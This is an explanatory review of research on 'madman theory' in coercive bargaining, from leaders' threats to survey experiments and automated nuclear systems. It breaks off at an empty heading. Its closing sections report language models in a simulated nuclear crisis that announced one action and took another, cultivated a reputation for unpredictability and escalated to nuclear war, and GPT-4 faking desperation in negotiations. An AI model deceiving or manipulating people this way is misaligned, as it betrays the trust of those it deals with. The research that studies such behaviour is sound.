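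Trump threatened annihilation in April and again in June, but won a ceasefire only the first time. Iran may have learned to discount such threats, or it may have trusted him less by June, so the comparison doesn't settle whether repetition weakened the threat. Yi points out that Iran had complied with an earlier nuclear agreement, which Trump abandoned in his first term, and argues that this is why harsher sanctions later failed to make it concede. After the attacks resumed in July, Iran had even less reason to expect that a concession would keep it safe.

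In *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, Boys observes that a leader who wants to seem irrational still depends on a belief that rational diplomacy can resolve the crisis. He adds that only Trump knows how far he is using the theory deliberately.

In eight months, Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland, Iran over the Strait of Hormuz, and Canada over dairy products and cars. A government that watches him do this may conclude that he will make another demand whatever it concedes. McManus's warning about dispositional madness, which scholars apply to Trump in All Rise News' *'Madman Theory' Fallacy*, helps explain why.

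Thomas Zeitzoff, whose evolutionary model with Little allowed for unusual attitudes to conflict, doubts that Trump's behaviour disproves theories of rational choice. In *It's a Mad World*, Zeitzoff (2026) notes that leaders also care about status, grievance and legacy, which scholars find harder to measure than money or votes. Trump may therefore have extreme preferences and pursue them rationally. Canada would still have to work out what would satisfy him.

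Yi argues that a government whose threats and promises nobody trusts has to rely on costly action. By December Trump was relying on the blockade, which had redirected 163 vessels and did not depend on what Iran thought of his state of mind.

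## What statistical studies and experiments on people find

Few leaders have had a reputation for madness, so it is easy to pick the ones who suit an argument. In *Four Types of Madness* (2019), McManus cites the political scientist Stephen Walt, who found it hard to think of any who had succeeded in foreign policy. Hitler's gain of the Sudetenland is one such success. But leaders thought to be sane often fail too, so a list of failures by leaders thought to be mad means little unless we know how often other leaders fail in similar disputes.

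McManus made that comparison in *Crazy like a Fox* (2021), the first test of madman theory on a large number of cases. Other researchers have tested the theory with surveys and with bargaining experiments on volunteers, and their results are more favorable to it than hers.

### A reputation measured in adjectives

Madman theory concerns what opponents believe, so McManus measured leaders' reputations rather than their actual mental health. She and three students began by searching news reports from 1986 to 2005 for the leaders most often described as crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017, *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage*).

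McManus's published article covers disputes up to 2010 and divides leaders into those with no reputation for madness, a slight one or a strong one. Across all pairs of states and years in the main sample, the leader on a given side has a slight reputation about 12% of the time and a strong one about 0.5% of the time. McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before, so that a dispute could not create the reputation that was supposed to explain it.

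Journalists' adjectives are a crude guide to what foreign ministries think of a leader. Western newspapers may call their governments' enemies mad, and a politician they quote may only be insulting a rival. McManus therefore repeated her calculations without quotations, then with only non-American sources, and then without English-speaking Western countries. Her finding that leaders with strong reputations for madness get attacked more often held in all three checks, but the smaller effect of a slight reputation was no longer statistically clear in the third. Counting words like "erratic" also can't distinguish a leader who is obsessed with one province from a leader who wants everything, so it can't test her typology.

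### More likely to be attacked

If seeming mad deters enemies, other states should start fewer disputes with leaders who seem mad. McManus tested this on 62,384 observations, each recording whether one state started a dispute (a threat, display or use of military force) with another in a given year. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so she included only pairs that were neighbours or otherwise likely to matter to each other. Even so, only 0.7% of the observations contain a new dispute.

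Her models give each characteristic of the two states a positive or negative score and convert the total into a probability. The table applies the scores for madness to a pair of states that would otherwise have the average chance of a dispute.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that the other state starts a dispute with him that year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Slight | 1.1% |
| Strong | 6% |

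This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for deterrence. McManus also found that leaders with a reputation for resolve were no more likely than others to become targets. So the higher risk seems to come from a reputation for madness, not from a fearsome reputation in general.

McManus reran the analysis in more than two dozen ways, changing the cut-off for a strong reputation, the control variables, the period over which she averaged the news reports and the kind of dispute she counted. A strong reputation was associated with more attacks every time. The effect shrank most, by about two-fifths on the model's scale, when she included only pairs of states that had clashed in the previous 15 years, so part of the original difference probably reflects earlier disputes.

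It is less certain that the reputation caused the attacks. A leader who invades his neighbour will frighten other governments and will also get called mad, and those governments may be responding to the invasion rather than to the reputation. McManus controlled for the number of disputes each leader had recently started, but a count cannot capture everything that was alarming about Saddam Hussein. He appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most affected this result, and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia appears in another four.

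### Who hits back

A leader might accept a greater risk of attack if his own threats worked better. To test whether they do, McManus examined whether targets reciprocated in 759 disputes, meaning that they responded with their own threat, display or use of force. She counted a dispute without reciprocation as a success for the state that started it. Targets reciprocated in 42% of the disputes.

With that figure as the baseline, her estimates imply that a target would hit back about 59% of the time against a leader with a strong reputation for madness and 35% of the time against one with a slight reputation. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that a slight reputation helps on average.

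McManus had to revise the article's most interesting result, on military strength, after the article appeared online in 2019. She had miscoded the variable for each state's share of a pair's military capabilities. In a corrigendum to *Crazy Like a Fox*, McManus (2020) recalculated every result. Most of her conclusions stood, but the results for military strength changed considerably. In the corrected version, a slight reputation for madness helps leaders of relatively weak states in the disputes they start.

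The next table shows what the corrected estimates imply for a dispute in which the target would otherwise retaliate 42% of the time.

| Leader's share of the pair's military capabilities | Target hits back if his reputation is slight | Target hits back if his reputation is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 39% | 68% |

The benefit of a slight reputation is statistically clear only when the leader's state holds less than about 40% of the capabilities. McManus attributes this to the problem of assurance. A strong state led by a madman could easily attack again after its opponent gave way, so the opponent resists at once. A weaker state is less able to attack again, so its opponent can more safely let one provocation pass.

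A slight reputation for madness helps the leader of a weak state in the crises he starts, but it also makes other states more likely to start disputes with him. If his state holds only 20% of the capabilities, the reputation raises the chance that the other state will start a dispute from 0.7% to about 1.9% a year. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many threats he wants to make and how badly an attack would hurt him.

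The crisis results are much less secure than the deterrence result. Leaders with strong reputations started only about 15 of the 759 disputes. The harm from a strong reputation disappears if reputations are averaged over five or ten years, and it is no longer statistically clear if quotations are left out of the news reports. The benefit of a slight reputation comes from one of several conditions that McManus tested, and testing several makes a chance finding more likely.

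Ellsberg's blackmailer and Nixon both wanted to change an existing situation, so one of McManus's checks is especially relevant to madman theory. She kept only the 491 disputes in which the initiating state wanted such a change, and found no sign that a strong reputation for madness made opponents more likely to retaliate. The estimate suggested slightly less retaliation, but it was so imprecise that it is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The evidence that strong madness harms compellence is therefore weak, as is any evidence that it helps.

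Leaders with strong reputations for madness were also less likely to retaliate when others started a dispute with them. The implied probability of retaliation is about 22%, compared with 42% for leaders with no such reputation. Governments that left these leaders alone for fear of retaliation were apparently overestimating the danger, at least on average. Perhaps those that did start disputes chose moments when the leader could not respond, since a careful government would be unlikely to provoke him otherwise.

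One version of the analysis includes each leader's record of recent bluffs. Opponents were no more likely to retaliate against leaders who had recently bluffed and, if anything, were less likely to. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each empty threat weakens the next one, although the reason may be that leaders who have been caught bluffing afterwards start only the disputes they expect to win.

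The early version of the project, which used fewer years of data and defined a strong reputation as one in the top 20%, reached a different result about crises. McManus and colleagues found that targets hit back 43% of the time against "really mad" leaders and 57% of the time against sane ones, which supports madman theory. But really mad leaders were also about two-thirds less likely than the others to change the situation in their favour or make the other side clearly yield.

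### Nuclear threats and promises on paper

Madman theory was invented because of nuclear threats, but most of the disputes McManus studied did not involve nuclear weapons. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann addressed nuclear threats in *The Madman Myth* (2017), two months after Trump took office. Their earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than states without them. They argued that a nuclear weapon is a poor tool for seizing territory, and that using one to punish a stubborn opponent would do the user too much harm for the threat to be believable.

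That second reason is the problem that seeming mad was supposed to solve. If madness worked well and many nuclear leaders used it, their threats should have succeeded more often than other leaders' threats. But few leaders have seriously tried it, so a handful of successes could go unnoticed among more than 200 threats. The data show that nuclear weapons do not usually win concessions, but provide little evidence about threats from nuclear leaders who seem unhinged.

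The well-known cases support this scepticism to different degrees. Khrushchev and Nixon got nothing they demanded. North Korea's use of the strategy is harder to call a failure, though other governments paid it mostly to limit its weapons programme.

A 2025 article in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* applies McManus's measure to the signing of nonaggression pacts, in which governments promise not to use force against each other. A leader's strong reputation for madness made a pact more likely, while a moderate one had no effect. The link was weaker for states that were far from the leader's country or had more allies to protect them.

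This suggests that neighbours take a madman's reputation seriously and seek assurance that he will leave them alone. Saudi Arabia signed a non-aggression pact with Saddam Hussein in 1989. In 1990 he invaded Kuwait, and the Saudis joined the coalition against him. It is debatable whether the mad leader gains from such a pact. He may want it because he is isolated, or because a record of peaceful agreements makes his demands elsewhere look limited, as Hitler's pacts with Poland and other states did for a while. His neighbour gives up little by signing except the option of attacking him first. If pacts count as concessions, the finding is evidence that strong madness works, but showing that it wins territory or money would require different evidence.

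### What the public makes of a madman

Historical data can't establish whether a reputation caused an outcome or merely accompanied it. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see different versions of a story, so any difference in their answers must come from the versions or from chance. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, used five such experiments to study madman theory abroad and at home.

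Schwartz found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage over a foreign adversary. People were more willing to concede to an erratic leader in some circumstances. He regards this as clearer support for madman theory than most earlier work had found. But perceived madness also did a leader significant harm at home, which he argues could erode the advantage abroad.

This is partly because voters want competent leaders. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, whose author had surveyed Americans on the question, adds that foreign governments can see when a leader is unpopular. They may then doubt that he can keep up a policy that hurts his own voters. For example, a foreign government might see a 20% chance that a sane president would impose a harmful tariff and a 30% chance that a seemingly mad one would. If there is also a one-in-three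 chance that public anger would soon force the seemingly mad president to drop it, the chance of a lasting tariff falls from 30% to 20%, and his threat is no more credible than the sane president's.

Nixon apparently understood that seeming mad could hurt a president at home. He kept his nuclear alert secret from Americans, and in 1973 he said privately that "we are never going to have a madman as president". Trump was less discreet in 2017, when, according to Responsible Statecraft, he told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to warn the South Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" instead of giving them 30 days to make trade concessions.

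This is almost the message that Nixon wanted his aides to spread. But Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, reportedly took the letter that would have ended the trade agreement off the president's desk. If Korean officials had known this, they would have had good reason to think that someone could restrain him. Trump's advisers were more loyal in his second term. The pressure that made him suspend his tariffs in April 2025, before any country had signed a deal, came from outside the White House.

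These episodes illustrate Schwartz's argument but cannot establish it, because markets and voters also dislike expensive tariffs when a sane president imposes them. The experiments are better evidence because they can vary how mad the leader seems while keeping the policy the same.

Surveys are more likely than McManus's data to favour madman theory, for several reasons. The researcher tells respondents how the leader behaves, so the leader does not have to communicate his madness or convince anyone that he is not acting, which Nixon failed to do. The survey also begins with the crisis already under way, whereas a real government that thought a neighbour mad might have armed itself, found allies or attacked years earlier, and McManus counts those attacks against the madman. Finally, respondents who concede do not have to live next to the leader afterwards.

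The survey respondents are also members of the public, whereas officials have intelligence reports, advisers and careers at stake, and may have met the leader. But McManus's data don't separate reputation from everything else about leaders like Saddam Hussein, as a survey can. It is quite possible that both findings are right, and that perceived madness slightly strengthens a particular threat while making the leader's overall position worse.

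*Crazy Like a Fox*, a lecture abstract from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, fits this reading. It holds that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. A leader seen as mad will do well if researchers ask people only whether they believe his threats, but will look much weaker if they also ask whether people expect peace after giving in.

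### Anger at the bargaining table

Psychologists have studied milder forms of irrational behaviour in negotiations over money, jobs and goods. In *Get Mad and Get More Than Even* (2006), Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens compared negotiators who showed anger with others who showed no emotion, in one experiment with a written scenario and another with face-to-face bargaining. The angry negotiators got more because they seemed tough, but only from people who had poor alternatives to a deal, since those with a good offer elsewhere had little reason to put up with them.

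Anger may also fail against a powerful opponent, such as one who can deal with someone else instead. Gerben van Kleef and Stéphane Côté tested this in *Expressing Anger in Conflict* (2007) by varying how much power people had in a negotiation and whether the other side's anger seemed appropriate. People with little power conceded to an angry opponent in either case. Powerful people who faced inappropriate anger demanded more than they would have from a calm opponent, apparently to retaliate.

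The laboratory finding that anger works best against a weak opponent seems to contradict McManus, who found that slight madness helps a leader whose state is weaker than its opponent. The results may differ because an angry negotiator in an experiment cannot come back with another demand, so a weak opponent loses only what he concedes. A weak state that concedes to a stronger one may invite further demands. Alternatively, the laboratory result may be more reliable, because McManus's finding rests on few disputes.

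*The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013), by Sinaceur, Hajo Adam, van Kleef and Adam Galinsky, reports experiments that come closer to Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer. In one, pairs negotiated in person, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or switched between anger and happiness. Another used messages from a simulated opponent, and a third used a written story in which a negotiator alternated between anger and disappointment. In each experiment, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator. They also felt less control over what would happen, which seemed to explain why they conceded more.

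British officials reacted somewhat like this to Khrushchev's moods in 1959, when they worried that firmness might provoke him. But Sinaceur and his colleagues compared unpredictability with steady anger, so their result does not show that a moody negotiator does better than a calm one with a good record of keeping his word. Khrushchev's opponents could also share their observations of him over several years, and some decided that his moods were deliberate.

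In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013), Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef studied "surface acting", in which a person shows anger without feeling it. They ran three experiments, using recorded and live negotiators. People demanded more from a negotiator who faked anger than from one who showed no emotion, because they trusted the faker less. When negotiators made themselves actually feel angry, which psychologists call "deep acting", people demanded less.

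This is the most discouraging laboratory finding for a leader who wants to pretend to be mad, because a bad performance leaves him with less than he would have got by keeping calm. It also fits the economists' models in an unexpected way. A claim that anyone can make should carry no information, but an unconvincing display reveals that the negotiator is willing to deceive the other person.

Leaders have some advantages over the people in these experiments when they fake anger. Many never meet their opponents, who can't see a forced scowl in a written threat. Leaders can also have aides deliver their threats, as Nixon planned to. This hides the signs that anger is faked, although real anger also loses its force when it is relayed.

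### What small stakes can show

Bargaining experiments have some value despite their small stakes. Participants respond to other people's behaviour within minutes, and researchers can change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a head of state. The experiments can show that people infer toughness from anger, that unpredictability makes them feel helpless and that pretence damages trust. Diplomats presumably react the same way, even if training and advice moderate their reactions.

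But the usual threat in a negotiation is to walk away, which a sane person might well do. If a seller wants £100 for a bicycle and a buyer offers £80, each can fear that the deal will fall through without thinking the other mad. Anger only makes refusal look more likely. The madman's threat is one that no sane person would carry out, and it is hard to recreate in an experiment because ethics committees would not let researchers inflict ruinous harm on participants.

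Ellsberg's arithmetic suggests that the laboratory result could understate what seeming mad can do when the harm is enormous. Suppose losing the sale would cost the seller £20, and the buyer's anger persuades him to drop his price by £10. His critical risk is 50%, so the anger has to convince him that the buyer will probably walk away if he doesn't lower the price. In a nuclear crisis the critical risk might be 1%, and a very slight suspicion that the other side would carry out its threat would be enough. The laboratory result could also overstate the effect, because people usually think harder before giving up territory than before giving up £10.

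Experiments also leave out most of the reasons for refusing a madman. The session ends after the bargain, so the other person doesn't have to fear further demands. That person also cannot strike first or call in allies, and the negotiator has no voters at home who might turn against him.

### Why the results differ

One large difference is which encounters the researchers can see. McManus can study how targets respond only after somebody has started a dispute, and a reputation for madness may have changed which disputes start. In a hypothetical case, a leader faces 100 opponents, of whom 60 are timid and would give way in a dispute and 40 are determined and would hit back. A sane leader has to start a dispute with each of them, and 40% hit back. A leader who seems mad frightens 50 of the timid ones into giving way without a dispute. He then starts disputes with the remaining 50 opponents,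 and 40 of them hit back. That is 80% of his disputes, twice the sane leader's rate, although both leaders win 60 concessions.

McManus tried to correct for this selection problem by estimating the start of disputes and the response to them together. A strong reputation for madness was still associated with more resistance, and she found no clear link between the unmeasured causes of the two stages. This makes the problem less worrying, but a statistical correction cannot recover concessions that nobody recorded as part of a dispute. Selection also cannot easily explain her finding about deterrence, because that analysis includes years without disputes. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness had fewer of these peaceful years, when they should have had more if seeming mad kept enemies from starting disputes.

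Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of success. A researcher who counts only military responses could treat South Korea's restraint after the sinking of the *Cheonan* as a success for Pyongyang, even though Pyongyang gained nothing from it. In an early finding by McManus and colleagues, the same leaders looked successful when success was measured by retaliation but unsuccessful when it was measured by who won. In a survey, a concession is a stated willingness to give in, while in a laboratory it is usually a sum of money that the participant has held for half an hour.

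The studies also differ in where the madness comes from. The leaders McManus studied earned their reputations in many ways, and some may really have been unstable. McManus and colleagues point out that true madness probably leads to strategic mistakes, so a leader with good judgement might get more out of the same reputation. McManus later excluded disputes that looked like blunders, but a strong reputation was still harmful. In Schwartz's surveys, the researcher supplies the reputation. Only Côté and his colleagues tested people who were pretending while someone watched them for signs of pretence.

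Nobody has tested the whole of Nixon's plan, in which a leader known to be sane deliberately builds a reputation for madness and then uses it. The closest evidence is on the separate steps. People concede somewhat more to an opponent they believe is erratic, but they punish one they catch faking. Leaders with a long-standing reputation for madness are attacked more often than other leaders.

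## What experiments find about threats made by or through machines

A leader who cannot convince anyone that he is mad could build a machine to carry out his threat. If the machine launches missiles whenever its sensors detect an attack, it doesn't help the target to know that a sane leader would hold back. The target instead needs to know whether the machine exists, whether it is on, and whether anyone can still turn it off.

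There are few historical cases, so some researchers have tested the idea by surveying people about an imaginary crisis. Others have had language models fight simulated wars or haggle over prices to see what happens when one model poses as unpredictable or desperate.

### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will explode automatically if the country comes under nuclear attack. Nobody can stop it, and Dr Strangelove, who advises the American president, explains that this is essential because it "rules out human meddling". The machine removes the option of backing down, as throwing away the steering wheel does in the game of chicken. But the Soviet leader has put off announcing it, so it does not deter the American general who sends his bombers to attack.

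The Soviet Union built a real system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", but it was less drastic. As Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Out of the Loop* (2025), someone first had to turn it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

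The officer in the bunker could have refused to launch, so Perimeter was less automatic than its nickname suggests. The Soviet Union also kept it secret during the Cold War, so it can have done little to make Soviet threats more believable. Because it responded only to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, it was no use for backing demands. North Korea's 2022 law has the same limit.

### Letting a computer decide

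Schwartz, who had earlier run the survey experiments on perceived madness, worked with Horowitz to study whether automation could support a more aggressive threat. They note that a leader who puts his missiles on alert, delegates authority to his officers or stakes his reputation in public still leaves a person to decide whether to launch. An automated system removes more of that choice, though people still have to design it, turn it on and perhaps decide not to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

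Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. He did not mention nuclear weapons, and said only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked anyway, and said whether they would support Britain taking part in the attack.

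Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of a NATO attack. In about half the questionnaires, Putin would make the final decision. In the rest, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would make it, launching automatically once early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

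In September 2023, 800 British citizens took this survey. After the ambiguous warning, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. After the explicit threats, automated or not, 56% thought so. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation made the explicit threat more believable still, raising the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points over the same threat under Putin's personal control. It also made people more reluctant to defy him: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would decide, compared with 10.9% when Putin would.

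Putting the computer in charge also added over 13 points to people's estimates of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident even if NATO respected the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear of an accident could help Russia, because brinkmanship works by making the target feel in danger.

But the same fear weakens the assurance that Britain will be safe if it holds back. Automation added about 12 points to the danger of crossing the line and about 13 to the danger of staying behind it. Holding back would therefore gain Britain no more safety than if Putin had kept control himself, so the automated threat should have been no more effective than the ordinary one. Perhaps respondents expected Russia to turn the system off once NATO gave way, or never compared the two risks and just reacted to the more frightening scenario.

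They had good reason to worry about accidents. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Perimeter would not have launched on that report alone, because it relied on detecting actual explosions. The system in the survey needed only a warning to launch, and no person checked the warning first.

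### Weaker wording and a sample of politicians

The statement that a computer would make the final decision is a strong one, since a government might well build in a way to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore left out that statement, and the matching one about Putin, in a second survey, of about 1,060 British citizens in February 2024. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable than the one under human control. The automated threat also seemed to make them more reluctant to cross the line, but this time the difference was small enough to be chance.

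In October 2024 the researchers showed the weaker wording to 117 Members of Parliament. Each MP read the ambiguous threat first, then both explicit threats in random order. In the table, a higher reluctance score means more opposition to crossing Putin's line.

| Threat | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Reluctance to cross it (seven-point scale) | Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it |
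|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | 2.5 | – |
| Explicit, under human control | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat only about half a percentage point more believable than the other explicit threat. That difference could easily be chance, as could the small difference in the risk of an accident. But automating the threat lowered the share of MPs who supported crossing the line by about 9 percentage points.

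Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this odd combination. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, partly because nobody can reason or bargain with a computer, and may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation would require MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because a 39% risk carries the same expected harm however confident they are in the estimate. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if the government could point to an unprecedented machine. A coercer would then gain by giving the target an excuse to back down, even if the target found the threat no more believable.

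An effect this small in a sample of 117 may not replicate. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent" across the three studies. The evidence that explicit threats work better than ambiguous ones is firmer, because that result appeared in all three.

### A loss of control that everyone could see

Everyone who read an explicit threat also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to his forces. Those who read about automation were also told that the agencies had confirmed the launch system was on. The surveys therefore test what happens when the target knows that the threatener has given up control, as if B had watched A throw out the steering wheel. They do not test the effect of an unverified claim, such as Khrushchev's about his rockets.

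Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the threat could be less effective if people doubted that the system was on, and they leave this for others to study. Suppose respondents in the first survey had heard only Putin's announcement, and three-quarters of them had dismissed it and assumed he would still decide for himself. The average advantage of automation would then have fallen from 12.3 points to about 3. If people expected any leader to announce such a system whether or not he had one, the advantage should disappear.

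Confirmation might be hard to get in a real crisis. Spies might learn that a government had built an automatic system but not whether it was switched on at the time, or whether the leader had kept a secret way to stop it.

The surveys also leave out what happens after a concession, and a real target may not concede at all. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence. India fought to push them out, and scholars who doubt that nuclear threats win territory often cite the case.

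The public samples did show some of the longer-term drawbacks for Russia. After an explicit threat, people saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to increase defence spending significantly and were less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly strengthen these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. Schwartz and Horowitz note that rearmament takes years while a concession comes at once, so a leader who cares mostly about the near future might accept later rearmament in return for a concession now.

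### Language models that pose as unpredictable

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models make the threats themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a harsher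 one by accident. The opponent saw the harsher move but not that it was an accident.

The table compares how the three models behaved and how their opponents judged them. The credibility ratings concern whether a model's recent actions matched its announcements.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponent rated it highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
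| Opponent rated it not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Wins and losses against the other models | 8–4 | 6–6 | 4–8 |

Gemini came closest to playing the madman. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote during a game against Claude. It also described its decisions as calculating beneath the performance. Payne compares Gemini to Nixon and doubts whether either calculated as shrewdly as claimed. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

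Gemini's actions were harsher than its announcements about 24% of the time and milder about 26% of the time. An opponent therefore learned little from its warnings or promises of restraint, a weakness Gemini shares with Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer.

Claude deceived its opponents more selectively. For minor actions, what it did matched what it announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, its actions were harsher than announced 70% of the time. Opponents kept trusting it, even though the history they saw each turn included these surprises. Claude beat Gemini in five of their six games, so a record of reliability on small matters seems to have been more useful than a reputation for general unpredictability.

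However, a model could gain territory by using nuclear weapons whether or not its opponent gave way, so winning the game does not show that it won concessions. Payne's more direct evidence on coercion is that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The share was lower after models actually used tactical nuclear weapons, although the paper gives it as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

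Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of these cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made only ten, so the tournament provides hardly any evidence about whether a threat works better when it comes from a player who seems mad. It mostly shows how a player fared when it behaved erratically.

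All three models were probably harder to coerce than human leaders. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When a model de-escalated, it fought less fiercely but offered nothing. The rules encouraged this because the side that acted less aggressively lost territory. The models also had no real cities to lose if they were defeated.

### A bluff that was not one

In one game, GPT-5.2 had announced more than it carried out for most of 18 turns. It was losing, and the deadline was near. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again, reasoning that all-out nuclear war would be "economic suicide" for it. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

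Gemini's reasoning was much like that of a sceptic about madman theory. Carrying out the threat would do a sane opponent too much harm, and this opponent, GPT-5.2, had backed down before. But GPT-5.2 had backed down when it still had time to wait. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. A record of empty threats is a poor guide to what a threatener will do once its situation has changed, and GPT-5.2 did not have to seem mad for its record to become misleading.

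The accidents gave the models another way to seem reckless. After an accident escalated one of its own moves, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more "risk-prone" than it was, and planned to exploit this "madman" impression. GPT-5.2 drew a similar conclusion after an accident in a game against Claude. Neither model had to fake anything, because the harsher move had really happened. Their notes are evidence of what they planned, but do not establish that either opponent gave way for this reason.

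### How much 21 games can show

Gemini's poor record could be bad luck. A player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about 19% of the time. Gemini also split its six games with GPT-5.2 evenly, so its losing record comes entirely from its games against Claude.

The script also encouraged the models to present themselves as unpredictable. Payne's profile of one of the two leaders described him as "unpredictable" and known for keeping his adversaries guessing. The opposing model was told that this leader was hard to predict and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Several of Gemini's remarks about its reputation come from games in which it played this leader. When Claude played him, it too wrote that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep the opponent guessing.

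But the script cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played this leader and Payne found no turn in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy. Still, the experimenter supplied the reputation that the opponents began with, as in Schwartz's surveys on madness, so the tournament does not show that a language model could create such a reputation by itself.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also expected newer versions to replace the three models soon, and by late 2026 they had. The results are best treated as a record of how these models played under one set of rules, which rewarded escalation.

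### Anger on a screen

Researchers were studying computers that display emotion well before today's language models existed. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) had people negotiate over several issues with computer agents. Some agents expressed anger and others happiness, through text or an on-screen face, and de Melo and colleagues compared them with a control version. Participants knew they were dealing with a computer.

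*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) summarises this early work as showing that an agent's anger or happiness could systematically change how readily people conceded. People could treat the computer's anger as information about what it would accept, even though they presumably did not think it was furious. Among human negotiators, according to *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations*, anger suggests the other side has high aspirations and will need more concessions before it agrees.

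*The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, found that displays of emotion tended to have a stronger effect when people believed another person was controlling the display. A machine's anger may therefore have less effect than a human's, even when the words and the face are identical.

In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011), people negotiated with several computer agents and then chose one as a partner in a game of trust. Among the agents that displayed emotion, people generally preferred those whose displays had matched their actions. Displays that carried no useful new information had little influence on the negotiation. Cheap-talk theory predicts this result, which suggests that a program that looked angry at every offer would soon have no effect.

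### Begging and insults

Later experiments had language models negotiate with each other. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4, then a leading model, play three bargaining games. In one, the players had several rounds of offers to agree on how to divide $100 that the first player held. If they never agreed, neither got anything.

The researchers told the second player either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent, and gave the first player no such instructions. They ran 80 games for each pairing. Pretending to be desperate raised the second player's payoff by about 20% against a standard GPT-4.

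A player that pleads desperation does not threaten to harm anyone. But the plea resembles feigned madness in that it worked even though any player could have made it, desperate or not. A rational opponent should have ignored it, but GPT-4 apparently did not, much as some people in Schwartz's surveys conceded to an erratic leader.

The insulting player's win rate overstated its success. In the game with $100, it got more than half the money in 82% of the games that counted, whereas an ordinary second player almost never did. But Bianchi and colleagues left ties out of that percentage, and they counted games without an agreement as ties. With failed negotiations included, the insulting player averaged about $49, roughly what an ordinary player got. For example, a player who gets $65 in three-quarters of its games and nothing in the rest would average just under $49.

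### What newer models do

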